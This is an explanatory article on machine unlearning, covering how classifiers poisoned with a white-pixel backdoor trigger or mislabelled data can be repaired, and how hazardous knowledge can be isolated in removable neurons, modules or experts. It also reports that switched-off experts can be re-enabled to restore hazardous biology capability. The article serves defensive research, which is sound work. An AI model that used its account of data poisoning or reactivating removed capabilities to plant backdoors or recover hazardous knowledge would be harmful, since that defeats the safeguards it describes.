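# Unlearning by moving unwanted data into separate neurons or modules and then removing them

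## What is unlearning, and what does it mean to give unwanted data its own units?

Machine unlearning is the problem of removing the effect of some training data from a trained model, ideally with much less computation than training a new one. Research on it began with privacy law, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the deletion of their data, and a company that has already trained a model on that data needs a way to comply. Researchers now also use the term for removing dangerous knowledge from language models, and for removing copyrighted books, artistic styles and bad data.

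Bad data is the easiest case to picture. A team trains an image classifier on 50,000 small photographs sorted into ten classes. After release, an audit of a random sample finds 100 photographs that have a few white pixels at the bottom right and are labelled "aeroplane", whatever they show. An attacker planted them. The classifier has learned to associate those pixels with the label, so anyone can get the answer "aeroplane" by whitening them in a new photograph. Security researchers call the white pixels a trigger and the learned association a backdoor. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used almost this set-up as a test, whitening 0.3% of the pixels in 500 training images and giving all 500 the same label.

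Bad labels also arise without an attacker. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) describes incorrect labels, overlapping class definitions and duplicate images in ImageNet-1k, a standard computer vision benchmark. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) covers two other common datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes). Its correction procedure changed the predictions on some training images before others, and many of the first to change look mislabelled or ambiguous.

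Suppose the attacker planted 500 photographs and the audit found 100 of them. Write $D$ for the training set, all 50,000 photographs. The corrupted data $D_c$ are the training examples that are mislabelled, of low quality or manipulated, whether or not anyone has found them: 500 here. The forget set $D_f$ holds the ones that somebody has found and handed to the unlearning method, so 100. Everything else is the retain set, $D_r = D \setminus D_f$. The name is a little misleading, because these 49,900 photographs include the 400 planted ones that the audit missed. The discovery rate is the fraction found,

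$$\alpha = \frac{|D_f|}{|D_c|},$$

which comes to 20% here. Anything below 100% counts as partial discovery. The team knows the size of $D_f$ but not the size of $D_c$, so outside a laboratory it can only estimate $\alpha$.

### Retraining from scratch as the reference

The obvious remedy is to discard the model and retrain without the forget set $D_f$. If $A$ is the training procedure and $D$ is the training data, the released model has weights $A(D)$ and the retrained one has weights $A(D \setminus D_f)$. Retraining takes about as much compute as the first training run, which rules it out for many large models, but it defines the target for unlearning. An unlearning algorithm $U$ takes the released model, the forget set and the training data, and should produce roughly the model that retraining would, with much less compute.

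Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so the comparison runs between two distributions of models. In the formal version that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take over from privacy research, $U$ succeeds with tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus D_f) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[U(A(D), D_f, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

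and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. With both tolerances at zero, no test could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one.

A model can meet this standard and still classify the forget set correctly, because retraining removes only what the forget set alone contributed. If we remove one clear photograph of a cat from the training set, the retrained model will very likely still recognise that cat, since thousands of other cats remain. The prediction does change if the removed cat photograph was labelled "chair", because the model could only have learned that answer from that photograph.

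### Untraining and unlearning

That is enough for a privacy request, but most people want much more when they ask for the removal of a backdoor or of knowledge about weapons. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the literature uses "unlearning" for two different problems, and they propose separating them. Untraining removes the influence of the examples in the forget set, and its reference model is $A(D \setminus D_f)$. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour those examples represent. If $D_{\text{full}}$ is the set of all training examples that show the behaviour, the reference model for unlearning is $A(D \setminus D_{\text{full}})$, a model trained without any of them.

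They illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because several other circles remain in the data, but it now gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. After unlearning, it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set.

Untraining and unlearning are the same problem when the forget set contains every example of the behaviour. They differ most when the forget set contains only typical examples. Unlearning then requires a large change to the weights, but untraining requires almost none, because a retrained model would have learned the same behaviour from the remaining examples.

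Triantafillou and colleagues call their definition a sketch, and it has a gap that matters later. A forget set that is only part of $D_{\text{full}}$ does not determine what the behaviour is. A hundred photographs with white pixels in one corner could be examples of "white pixels in that corner" or of "white pixels anywhere along the bottom edge", and an unlearning method has to generalise one way or the other. The definition also assumes that a definite subset of the data produced the behaviour, but a very general ability such as detecting edges may have no natural subset to leave out. Most papers, including those that introduced the methods described below, still use "unlearning" for both problems.

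### Correcting bad data when much of it is still undiscovered

The team in the example faces a problem that Goel and colleagues named corrective unlearning, which is repairing a trained model when only some of the corrupted data has been found. They assume that the found examples are a random sample of all the corrupted ones. They judge a method by its accuracy on the affected inputs, scored against the correct labels, which later work calls healing, and by its accuracy on everything else, or utility. Removing corrupted data should improve the model, at least on the affected inputs, whereas removing a person's genuine records tends to make it slightly worse.

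Retraining on the retain set does not do this job. In the example, the new model would train on 400 photographs with white corners and the label "aeroplane", and it would learn the backdoor again. Goel and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images, varied the discovery rate from 10% to 100%, and retrained from scratch each time without the discovered images. Accuracy on images with the trigger did not improve while the discovery rate was below 80%. At 80%, 100 poisoned images remained among about 49,600, which was still too many. Retraining worked better when they instead swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. In that case, the repair improved steadily as the discovery rate rose. The damage from the missed examples evidently depends on their regularity, meaning how alike they are.

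The right reference for the team is therefore $A(D \setminus D_c)$, a model trained without any of the corrupted data, found or not. This is unlearning in the narrow sense, with $D_c$ in place of $D_{\text{full}}$, and Triantafillou and colleagues classify corrective unlearning that way. The fit is loose for random label errors, which share no concept beyond being wrong. Nobody can compute this reference in practice, because that would require identifying the missing 400 photographs, but researchers can compute it in experiments because they planted the corruption themselves.

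So a good method can beat retraining on the retain set, which would make no sense if the aim were untraining. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) report such a result in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, whose method adds neurons to a trained classifier and later discards them. They scored each method by multiplying healing by utility and averaging over three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates. Retraining scored 48.5 and REM scored 73.4.

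### Moving the influence, then removing it

Most unlearning methods involve searching for the weights that already carry the unwanted data's influence and altering them. The alternative is to train the model so that this influence collects in dedicated units, and then remove those units, leaving the base model. Depending on the architecture, a unit can be a single neuron, a small block of neurons (a module), or an expert. Experts are the many parallel sub-networks in a "mixture-of-experts" language model, where a component called the router picks a few of them for each piece of text.

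The first step, redirection, controls which units take part in training on each example. A classifier can use a mask, a fixed list of the dedicated units that are active for a given training image. In a language model, a rule can let text about a hazardous subject update only the dedicated experts and let ordinary text update only the others.

The word also appears in the full name of LUNAR, a method that Shen, Qiu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025). LUNAR retrains a single matrix in a language model so that questions about the forget set push the internal activations towards a region where the model says it cannot answer. It removes no units, so it is a different idea despite the shared word.

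Altering existing weights to remove unwanted data may harm good behaviour that uses the same weights, and separate units are meant to avoid this. Goel and colleagues saw this problem with Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method that finds the weights most important to the forget set, relative to their importance for the retain set, and shrinks them. It was the only method they tested that removed the backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned images were known. But it also lowered accuracy on unaffected images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, by 8.9 percentage points from the original model's 90.5%. The other methods left that accuracy almost unchanged but did not remove the backdoor when few of the poisoned images were known.

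The damage can be far worse in language models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared nine in-place methods with REX, the paper's own method of adding removable experts. It measured hazardous biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a four-way multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, and general knowledge with the broad exam MMLU. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the forget set, lowered Qwen3.5's WMDP-Bio score to 25.0%. It also lowered the MMLU score from 82.4% to 28.1%, so the model had lost nearly all of its general knowledge as well.

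Still, shared weights don't always cause this kind of damage. The same comparison tested RMU, a gentler method that scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous text while holding those of ordinary text in place. RMU cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 83.2% to 44.1% and left MMLU accuracy at 82.4%. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) resets the weights most closely tied to the forget set, then completes the unlearning by fine-tuning. It reports successful corrective unlearning with only 10% of the corrupted data identified. The argument for dedicated units therefore can't depend on every other method failing.

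If the first step successfully moves the unwanted data's influence into separate units, those units can be removed without taking out anything that good behaviour uses. The approach depends mostly on that step. Some of the unwanted influence may stay in the base model, where removing the units does not affect it. Useful knowledge may also drift into the dedicated units during training and be lost when they are removed, which reduces the model's utility.

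### Units added later and units reserved early

REM and REX add dedicated units to a finished model, while other methods reserve them before training begins. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) do this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* with GRAM, which places a small module for each sensitive domain beside a language model's main network. In their main experiment, the domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. When the model trains on a batch of virology text, the virology module is active and learns from it, while the modules for the other domains stay inactive.

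The advantage of reserving units early is that much of the influence collects in its module as the model first learns it, so it never has to be moved. However, this requires a full training run under the special procedure, and the developer must decide beforehand what might need removing. A developer can guess that virology will be sensitive, but the team with the poisoned photographs could not have reserved neurons for white corners because it did not know about them.

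Adding units later suits that team and anyone who already has an expensive trained model. But by then the base model has learned the backdoor, and adding empty neurons does not remove it. Further training alone will not move the backdoor's influence into the new neurons either, because, as Schoepf and colleagues point out, training most easily reuses neurons that already contain the information. A method that adds units late therefore has to weaken the influence in the base model as well as provide new neurons to hold it.

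### Deleting units and switching them off

Schoepf and colleagues write that the added units can be "discarded or deactivated". The choice makes no real difference to the model's answers. Wherever Jin and colleagues measured both options on their language models, blocking the router from choosing the new experts gave scores within one standard error of those from physically removing them.

Deleted units are gone from the model file, but switched-off units keep their weights there, so anyone who can edit the file can switch them on again. For example, when Jin and colleagues put the removed experts back into Qwen3.5, with no further training, its WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. In GRAM, a module can also be partly on. As Roland and colleagues raised the weight on a single module from zero to one, the capability returned to the level of an ordinary model while performance on general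 text stayed the same.

Sometimes the module is meant to be switched back on. A company that runs the model on its own servers could turn on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and keep it off for everyone else, without maintaining two models. Once the company publishes the weights, it can no longer control who turns the module on, which is why Roland and colleagues suggest removing such modules before an open release. In a poisoned classifier, the neurons that have absorbed a backdoor aren't worth keeping, and turning them back on would presumably restore the backdoor, so the team should delete them.

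But deleting the units removes only what has collected in them. After Jin and colleagues cut the new experts out of Qwen3.5, the model still scored 62.9% on WMDP-Bio. The score fell to 32.4% only after they also edited the remaining weights in place with RMU.

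## Why do standard unlearning methods fail on some kinds of corrupted data?

Most unlearning methods for image classifiers assume that the forget set contains all the unwanted data. Schoepf and colleagues dropped that assumption and varied the corrupted data's discovery rate and regularity. Every earlier method they tried works for some combinations of discovery rate and regularity but fails badly for others, mostly because of how the method works.

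They placed three tasks along the regularity axis, and in the main experiments each task corrupts 1,000 of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. Random label swaps are the least regular. Each chosen photograph gets an arbitrary wrong label, so seeing a frog labeled "ship" doesn't help you predict the next error. The middle task swaps the labels of photographs from two classes, such as cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues point out that this can happen without an attacker, when annotators misread the instructions for telling two classes apart. The white-pixel trigger from the earlier example is the most regular. Testing each task at ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100%, gives thirty combinations.

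### Measuring how alike the corrupted examples are

Two older scores help to make "regularity" more exact. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a memorization score for a single training example. With $A$ as the training procedure, $D$ as the training set and $(x_i, y_i)$ as an image and its label,

$$\text{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \; - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\})}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

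The first term is how often models trained on everything give the image its assigned label, and the second is how often models trained on everything except that image do. If 98% of the models trained on our frog call it a ship, and 1% of the others do, the score is 0.97. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

Feldman argues that networks memorize wrong labels because natural data has a long tail of rare cases, and a learner with a single example of something cannot tell a rare but useful case from a useless oddity, so it is safer to fit both. This argument doesn't cover a wrong label on an ordinary frog image, where thousands of other frog images show what the label should be, but networks tend to fit those labels too. Feldman notes that standard training can reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet even when every label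 is random. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), a follow-up experiment by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, confirmed that networks memorize outliers and mislabelled examples, along with unusual examples that improve accuracy on similar test images.

A poisoned photograph, by contrast, has a memorization score close to zero. If we remove one of the 1,000 photographs with white pixels and retrain, the new model still learns the association from the other 999 and labels the removed photograph "aeroplane". Both terms in the score are therefore close to one. The network has learned a rule that links white pixels to "aeroplane", and by this measure it has not memorized the individual photograph.

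Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, measured the same contrast from the other side. Their consistency score asks how well a model predicts an example's label from other examples alone, for training sets of many sizes:

$$C(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_n\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{S,\,|S| = n}\big[\Pr[f(x; S \setminus \{(x, y)\}) = y]\big]\Big].$$

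Here $S$ is a random training set of $n$ examples, and $f(x; S)$ is the answer that a model trained on $S$ gives for $x$. The inner average, for one size $n$, resembles the second term of Feldman's score. A high value means that a model needs only a few other examples to predict this one's label. A value near zero means that even a model trained on a large set without the example gives a different answer from its label. Their analogy is the English past tense, where "need" becomes "needed" by a rule that covers most verbs, but speakers have to remember that "seek" becomes "sought". Computing the score directly for CIFAR-10 would require training more than two trillion models, so they estimated it from 2,000 models at each of several training-set sizes. Mislabelled and ambiguous images had the lowest scores.

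Schoepf and colleagues adapt this score by drawing $S$ only from the corrupted data $D_c$, so that it measures how well corrupted examples predict one another's corrupted labels. For random swaps, a model trained on the other errors could at best learn that the true class is always wrong, and it would then guess each example's wrong label about one time in nine. For swapped classes, the model could predict the corrupted labels by learning to tell cats from dogs with the names exchanged, but this would take a fair number of examples. The model would need only a handful of examples to learn the trigger.

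However, the adapted score can be high merely because the photographs share a label. A model trained only on the poisoned photographs would label any image "aeroplane", with or without white pixels. A thousand unrelated photographs mislabelled "aeroplane" would therefore also score high, although they share no visual pattern that a model could learn among 49,000 correct examples. The informal idea of a shared pattern is probably a better guide to what follows.

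### What 900 missed photographs do to a retrained model

Suppose the team finds 10% of the 1,000 corrupted photographs. Those 100 form the forget set. The remaining 49,900 photographs, including the 900 corrupted ones the team missed, form the retain set. The team then retrains from scratch on the retain set.

If the corruption is a trigger, the new model learns the backdoor again, as in the earlier example with 400 missed photographs. The easiest way to fit all 900 is to associate white pixels with "aeroplane". The association then applies to every image with those pixels, including the 100 that the team removed and any new photograph that an attacker alters, so removing the 100 has achieved nothing. Far fewer than 900 photographs can have this effect. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when the whole attack consisted of 100 photographs, 0.2% of the training set.

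If the corruption is random label errors, no rule covers the 900 that remain, so the network can fit them only one at a time. Learning to call one photograph of a frog a ship has little effect on how it classifies other frogs. The new model gets most of the 100 removed photographs right because it has trained on thousands of similar photographs with correct labels. If it classifies the removed photographs with about 90% accuracy and memorizes every remaining error, healing is about $0.9\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the discovery rate. That is 9% when the team has found a tenth of the errors and 45% when it has found half. Each discovery repairs roughly one photograph, whereas with the trigger, healing stays near its floor until few poisoned photographs are left, and then jumps.

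In practice, networks memorize somewhat less than this. Before any unlearning, a full-size network classified 15% of the corrupted photographs correctly, averaged over the three tasks, and a network with half the capacity classified 35% correctly. Schoepf and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller network having less room to memorize individual errors.

They also checked whether the damage spreads by comparing accuracy on the corrupted training photographs with accuracy on new images that had the same kind of corruption. For triggers, the relationship between the two was almost linear. For random swaps, there was little correlation because the errors in the training set had no counterpart in the new images. They therefore measure healing on the training photographs, since the effect of random swaps would hardly show on new images.

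Swapped classes fall in between. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs in each class, so 900 missed swaps leave about 9% of the cats and dogs with the wrong label. The correct labels far outnumber the wrong ones, so the model learns the right boundary but confuses some images near it. Goel and colleagues had to swap 5,000 labels, half of all the cats and dogs, before the effect on new images was clear. Their main trigger experiment needed only 500 photographs.

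### Fine-tuning, SCRUB and Bad Teacher

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and several methods that need less also work by training on the retain set. The simplest is fine-tuning, which continues to train the released model on the retain set only and relies on the tendency of neural networks to forget what they are no longer trained on. In the example, however, the retain set still contains the 900 missed photographs, which keep reinforcing the trigger association the model has already learned. If the corruption is random errors instead, fine-tuning reinforces the 900 unidentified wrong labels and can at best make the model forget the other 100.

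SCRUB, from Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, adds active forgetting. It keeps a frozen copy of the released model as a "teacher" and trains a second copy, the "student", to agree with the teacher on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set. Let $d(x; w)$ be the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the teacher's and the student's predictions on $x$, where $w$ are the student's weights. Let $\ell$ be the ordinary training loss, and $N_r$ and $N_f$ the sizes of the two sets. The student minimises

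$$\frac{a}{N_r}\sum_{x \in D_r} d(x; w) \; + \; \frac{b}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} \ell(f(x; w), y) \; - \; \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x \in D_f} d(x; w),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ to balance the terms. Optimising all three at once made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between a pass over the forget set and a pass over the retain set, and finishes with extra passes over the retain set to restore accuracy.

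The 900 missed photographs belong to $D_r$, so the first term of this formula rewards the student for copying the poisoned teacher's answer, "aeroplane". The second term rewards it for matching the label, which is also "aeroplane". Only the third term opposes the trigger, and it applies to just 100 photographs. Training also ends with steps on the retain set. Kurmanji and colleagues designed SCRUB partly to repair confusion from wrong labels, but in their tests the forget set contained all the mislabelled examples.

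The contaminated retain set explains only part of SCRUB's trouble on CIFAR-10. Goel and colleagues also poisoned PCam, a medical dataset with two classes, tissue with and without signs of cancer. SCRUB worked well there even when they had found only a small part of the poison, although the retain set was just as contaminated. Moving away from the wrong label leads to the right one when there are two classes, but to any of nine others when there are ten, as in CIFAR-10. Part of the trouble must therefore be that disagreement with the teacher doesn't determine the correct label.

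Bad Teacher has this second problem in a purer form. In *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2023), the student copies the released model on the retain set and a randomly initialised network on the forget set. The random network's predictions carry no information, so the student's predictions on the forget set become uninformative too. That may be a reasonable aim for the tasks the paper tested, forgetting a random subset of the data and forgetting a whole class, but it is the wrong aim for corrupted data, where the model should classify the frog as a frog. Goel and colleagues found that Bad Teacher did poorly on both triggers and swapped classes. Finding more of the bad photographs removes them from the retain set, but the student still copies noise on the forget set.

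### Potion and gradient ascent

The alternative is not to train on the retain set at all. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, built on Selective Synaptic Dampening, the method that removed backdoors at low discovery rates but cost several points of accuracy. Both methods estimate an importance $I_i$ for every weight $\theta_i$, which is roughly how strongly the network responds to a small change in that weight. They do this once for the forget set and once for the whole training set, and then shrink the weights that matter disproportionately to the forget set:

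$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, I_i(D)}{I_i(D_f)},\, 1\right)\theta_i \quad \text{whenever } I_i(D_f) > \tau\, I_i(D).$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets how many weights change, and $\lambda$ sets how much they change. The 900 missed photographs count toward $I_i(D)$, but they hardly affect it because they are only 1.8% of the 50,000 examples in the average. No training step uses them, so they can't bring the trigger back.

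Potion changes how importance is estimated so that there are fewer extreme values. Otherwise, a weight whose importance to the training set is wrongly estimated as near zero will seem specific to the forget set and be shrunk. Potion also sets $\tau$ automatically, starting with a cautious threshold and loosening it until accuracy on the forget set, scored against the corrupted labels, drops to a fifth of its starting value. Accuracy shouldn't drop to zero because some of the photographs labelled "aeroplane" do show aeroplanes, and only a damaged model would get those wrong.

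Potion works very well on triggers. Across the poisoning tasks of Goel and colleagues, it recovered on average 93.7% of the accuracy that a model trained without poison would have on triggered images, compared with 83.4% for Selective Synaptic Dampening and 40.7% for retraining. Ordinary accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points instead of 5.7. Given a single poisoned photograph, Potion still recovered 68%, though results varied widely between runs.

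Potion relies on the unwanted influence occupying a small set of weights. To check for this, Goel and colleagues plotted the ratio $I_i(D_f)/I_i(D)$ for every weight. With a trigger, a few weights had ratios as high as 800, but with swapped classes none reached 200. Selective Synaptic Dampening accordingly gave no improvement on swapped classes. Random errors should be harder still, because the influence of a hundred unrelated photographs is unlikely to be concentrated in the same weights. Potion's stopping rule probably makes matters worse, since it keeps loosening the threshold until the model stops predicting the forget set's wrong labels, and by then it has shrunk much of the network. Averaged over the whole map, Potion reduced CIFAR-10 models' accuracy on clean test images from 90% to 53%.

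Gradient ascent is cruder. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and ascent moves them the other way on the forget set:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(D_f),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}(D_f)$ is the loss on the forget set with its corrupted labels. Schoepf and colleagues stop when accuracy on those labels falls below 20%. If the 100 known photographs carry a trigger, the step weakens the association they share, and this also helps the 900 that nobody has found. If they are random errors, the method has to undo a hundred separate facts, and success on one frog does nothing for the next. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that ascent does worse here because such errors are spread over many weights, so that erasing them damages other knowledge. Nothing in the formula protects that knowledge, and Negative Preference Optimization,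 a variant that makes the ascent less prone to collapse, appears later as one component of REM.

### The retain set brings corruption back, and leaving it out costs accuracy

Schoepf and colleagues see a dilemma behind these failures. Training on the retain set keeps the model accurate but also reteaches it the corruption that was missed. A method can avoid this by not using the retain set, but then it can't repair the accuracy it destroys. Their CIFAR-10 averages fit this fairly well. Retraining, fine-tuning, SCRUB and Bad Teacher all kept clean accuracy between 90% and 91%, but healed only 46% to 54% of the corrupted photographs. Gradient ascent healed 64% but lowered clean accuracy to 87%.

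Gradient ascent's loss of three points is tolerable, so the second half of the dilemma is less serious for that method than it sounds. The reset-and-fine-tune method of Newatia and colleagues may be an exception to the first half, since it trains on the retain set but reportedly still works at low discovery rates. Schoepf and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

Contamination also makes it hard for the team to know whether a repair has worked. Suppose a method removes the backdoor perfectly. Of the 900 missed photographs, about 90 really are aeroplanes, and the repaired model's predictions don't match the labels of the other 810. This lowers measured accuracy on the retain set by 1.6 percentage points, and the team cannot tell the drop from real damage. If it tunes the method to keep retain-set accuracy high, it will tend to pick a setting that leaves the backdoor in. Potion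 avoids this by monitoring only the forget set.

Sometimes the team could instead use the 100 known photographs to find the other 900, and then retrain on clean data. White pixels in one corner, for example, are easy to search for once somebody has noticed them. But attackers try to make triggers imperceptible, and Goel and colleagues cite results from learning theory suggesting that the search may be impossible when the known set is small, the data has many dimensions (a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072) and the manipulation is subtle.

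Random errors are easier to find, even without a forget set. Jiang and colleagues assigned random labels to a quarter of CIFAR-10 and ranked the examples by how quickly a network learned them. The slowest quarter contained over 95% of the bad labels. They knew how many bad labels to look for, but a real team would not, and could remove too many examples. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, removing the lowest-ranked examples improved accuracy at first, then reduced it as the removals moved past mislabeled examples to rare but correctly labeled ones. The same test would probably miss examples with a trigger, because they support one another and a network learns such examples fastest.

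### What an average over the map hides

Gradient ascent had a combined score for healing and utility of 55.5 on CIFAR-10, averaged over the whole map. Retraining scored 48.5, SCRUB 42.7, Bad Teacher 41.6 and Potion 36.2. Earlier comparisons, including that of Goel and colleagues, left gradient ascent out because it had a reputation as a weak baseline.

The ranking uses average scores, so it is a poor guide to how well a method will repair a particular kind of corruption. A method that scored 85 on two of the three tasks and zero on the third would average about 57, the same as a method that scored 57 on all three, but only the second would be safe to use on corruption of an unknown kind. Gradient ascent is closer to the uneven case, since it fails across whole regions of the map. Potion has a low average even though it had the best earlier results on triggers.

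The ranking of methods also depends on the set-up. When Schoepf and colleagues corrupted only 100 photographs in Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, gradient ascent scored 38.1 despite its strong average on CIFAR-10, well behind SCRUB at 54.5 and retraining at 51.5. With so few corrupted photographs, those the audit missed did less harm, and methods that train on the retain set kept working at higher regularity and lower discovery rates.

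## How did neurons reserved for memorized examples work, and why do they miss shared concepts?

All the methods in that comparison start from a finished model, after the bad examples have already influenced some of its weights. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) introduced Example-Tied Dropout, which changes the first training run instead. It reserves some neurons in each layer for what the network memorizes about single examples, then switches them off once training ends. REM is based on this method. Example-Tied Dropout removes the influence of random label errors very well, but it does almost nothing to remove a backdoor.

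### Where a network stores a wrong label

Maini and colleagues tested whether networks memorize odd examples in their last few layers, as many researchers believed at the time. They used image classifiers trained with 10% of the labels randomly wrong. In one experiment, they reset a single layer of a trained network to its random starting weights, froze the other layers, and retrained that layer on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers evidently held enough information to reproduce those labels.

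They then looked for individual neurons. In a convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, they counted each channel (one filter's output across the whole image) as a neuron. For one training image at a time, they found the channel that mattered most to that image's prediction and least to a random batch of other images, set its output to zero, and repeated this until the prediction changed. On average, they had to zero 5.1 channels for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Zeroing the channels found for a mislabelled image also did less damage to predictions on the rest of the training set.

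Those few channels were scattered over many layers, which would be consistent with the trouble Potion and gradient ascent have with random errors. Searching for each wrong label's channels separately would also be slow. Maini and colleagues instead chose in advance where the memorization should be stored.

### A fixed mask for each training image

Example-Tied Dropout splits a layer's channels into general neurons and memorization neurons. A layer with 200 channels, for example, might have 100 of each. The general neurons are active for every image. Before training starts, the method also randomly assigns each training image 20 of the 100 memorization neurons. These 20 are the image's mask, and they stay the same throughout training.

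Write $z_j$ for the output of channel $j$ and $m_{ij}$ for the mask of image $i$. The next layer receives

$$\tilde z_j = m_{ij}\, z_j,$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 for all the general neurons and for the 20 memorization neurons on the image's list, and 0 for the other 80. A neuron multiplied by zero has no effect on the prediction, so the image contributes nothing to that neuron's updates. At test time every memorization neuron gets a zero and only the general neurons remain. A new photograph has no mask anyway, because it never took part in training.

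Ordinary dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, also turns off neurons during training. But it picks a new random set at every step, so no neuron stays tied to a particular image.

Many images share each memorization neuron. In the example, each neuron is in the masks of about 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, and two images share four of their 20 neurons on average. Only the combination of neurons belongs to a single image, and there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible combinations.

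Maini and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-9, in this way on three datasets with 10% random label errors. In the table below, accuracy on mislabelled images means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Memorization neurons | Correctly labelled training images | Mislabelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | on | 99.9% | 99.3% | 79.3% |
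| CIFAR-10 | off | 90.8% | 3.1% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | on | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| MNIST | off | 99.2% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | on | 99.9% | 99.6% | 89.5% |
| SVHN | off | 95.8% | 1.4% | 89.6% |

On CIFAR-10, switching off the reserved neurons removed nearly all the memorized wrong labels and raised test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Fewer active neurons don't explain this result. In the network in the table, 40% of the neurons were general. Maini and colleagues matched that share using ordinary dropout and a sparse network, and both methods still fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels.

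Switching off the memorization neurons lowered accuracy on the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 training images by nine points. Most of the images the network then got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset. Example-Tied Dropout treats a rare but correct example just like an error, since the network has to memorize both, but by Feldman's long-tail argument some of this memorization is worth keeping. A developer can keep more of it by raising the share of general neurons. When Maini and colleagues raised that share from 10% to 60%, using the larger of two mask sizes, accuracy on correctly labelled images after the switch-off rose from 86.9% to 95.0%, but agreement with the wrong labels also rose, from 2.8% to 6.9%.

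The method needs no forget set. Every training image gets a mask, whether or not the image is corrupted, so it doesn't matter what fraction of the corrupted images has been discovered. This is a large advantage over retraining for a team whose data has random label errors.

### Why memorization collects in the reserved neurons

The general neurons take part in every training step, including those on mislabelled images, so nothing in the design stops them from memorizing too. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) explains why they memorize less. The paper studies language models, which can learn to recite passages that occur many times in the training text. It calls the reserved neurons memorization sinks, and each passage has its own fixed mask that determines which of them are active.

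Each time a network trains on a repeated passage, it learns the passage a little better, and the following steps on other text partly undo this. Ghosal and colleagues showed this cycle by training a model on one story every 40 steps and plotting the loss on that story. Under ordinary training, the loss still swung widely late in the run. With sinks, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower, because training on most of the other text did not change the story's sinks. Once the sinks predict a passage well, the loss on it is small, so further training does little to make the shared neurons memorize it.

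Image classifiers show the same kind of interference. In their noisy-label experiments, Maini and colleagues found that the mislabelled 10% of the data contributed as much to the size of the weight updates as the other 90%, and pushed the weights in nearly the opposite direction.

For a simplified one-layer model, Ghosal and colleagues derive bounds on how strongly each group of neurons favours the memorized next word. Suppose that training has $N$ steps, that $k$ of them are on the repeated passage, and that a fraction $\rho$ of the other passages also activate its sinks. Then

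$$\text{shared neurons} \;\le\; \gamma\big[k(1 - c_{\min}) - (N-k)\,\epsilon\, c_{\min}\big],$$

$$\text{sinks} \;\ge\; \gamma\big[k(1 - c_{\max}) - (N-k)\,\rho\,\epsilon\, c_{\max}\big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ measures how similar the activations for different passages are, and $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are limits on the probability that the model gives any one word. The first term in each line is learning and the second is forgetting. In the sinks, the forgetting term is multiplied by $\rho$, so they retain more when fewer other passages use them. The derivation assumes that no other passage has the same next word, so every training step on other text weakens the memory.

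The small-scale test trained a model with about 344 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple children's stories. A hundred stories appeared 128 times each, and another 20,000 appeared once. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. With the reserved neurons switched off, the test model's loss on them was about two thirds of what a model that had not memorized them would have. That loss was still rising towards the end of training, so the shared neurons had picked up some of the stories early on and were losing them. On new stories, the model did as well as an ordinary one and better than a model trained without the repeated stories, so the shared neurons had kept the general skills learned from the repeated stories.

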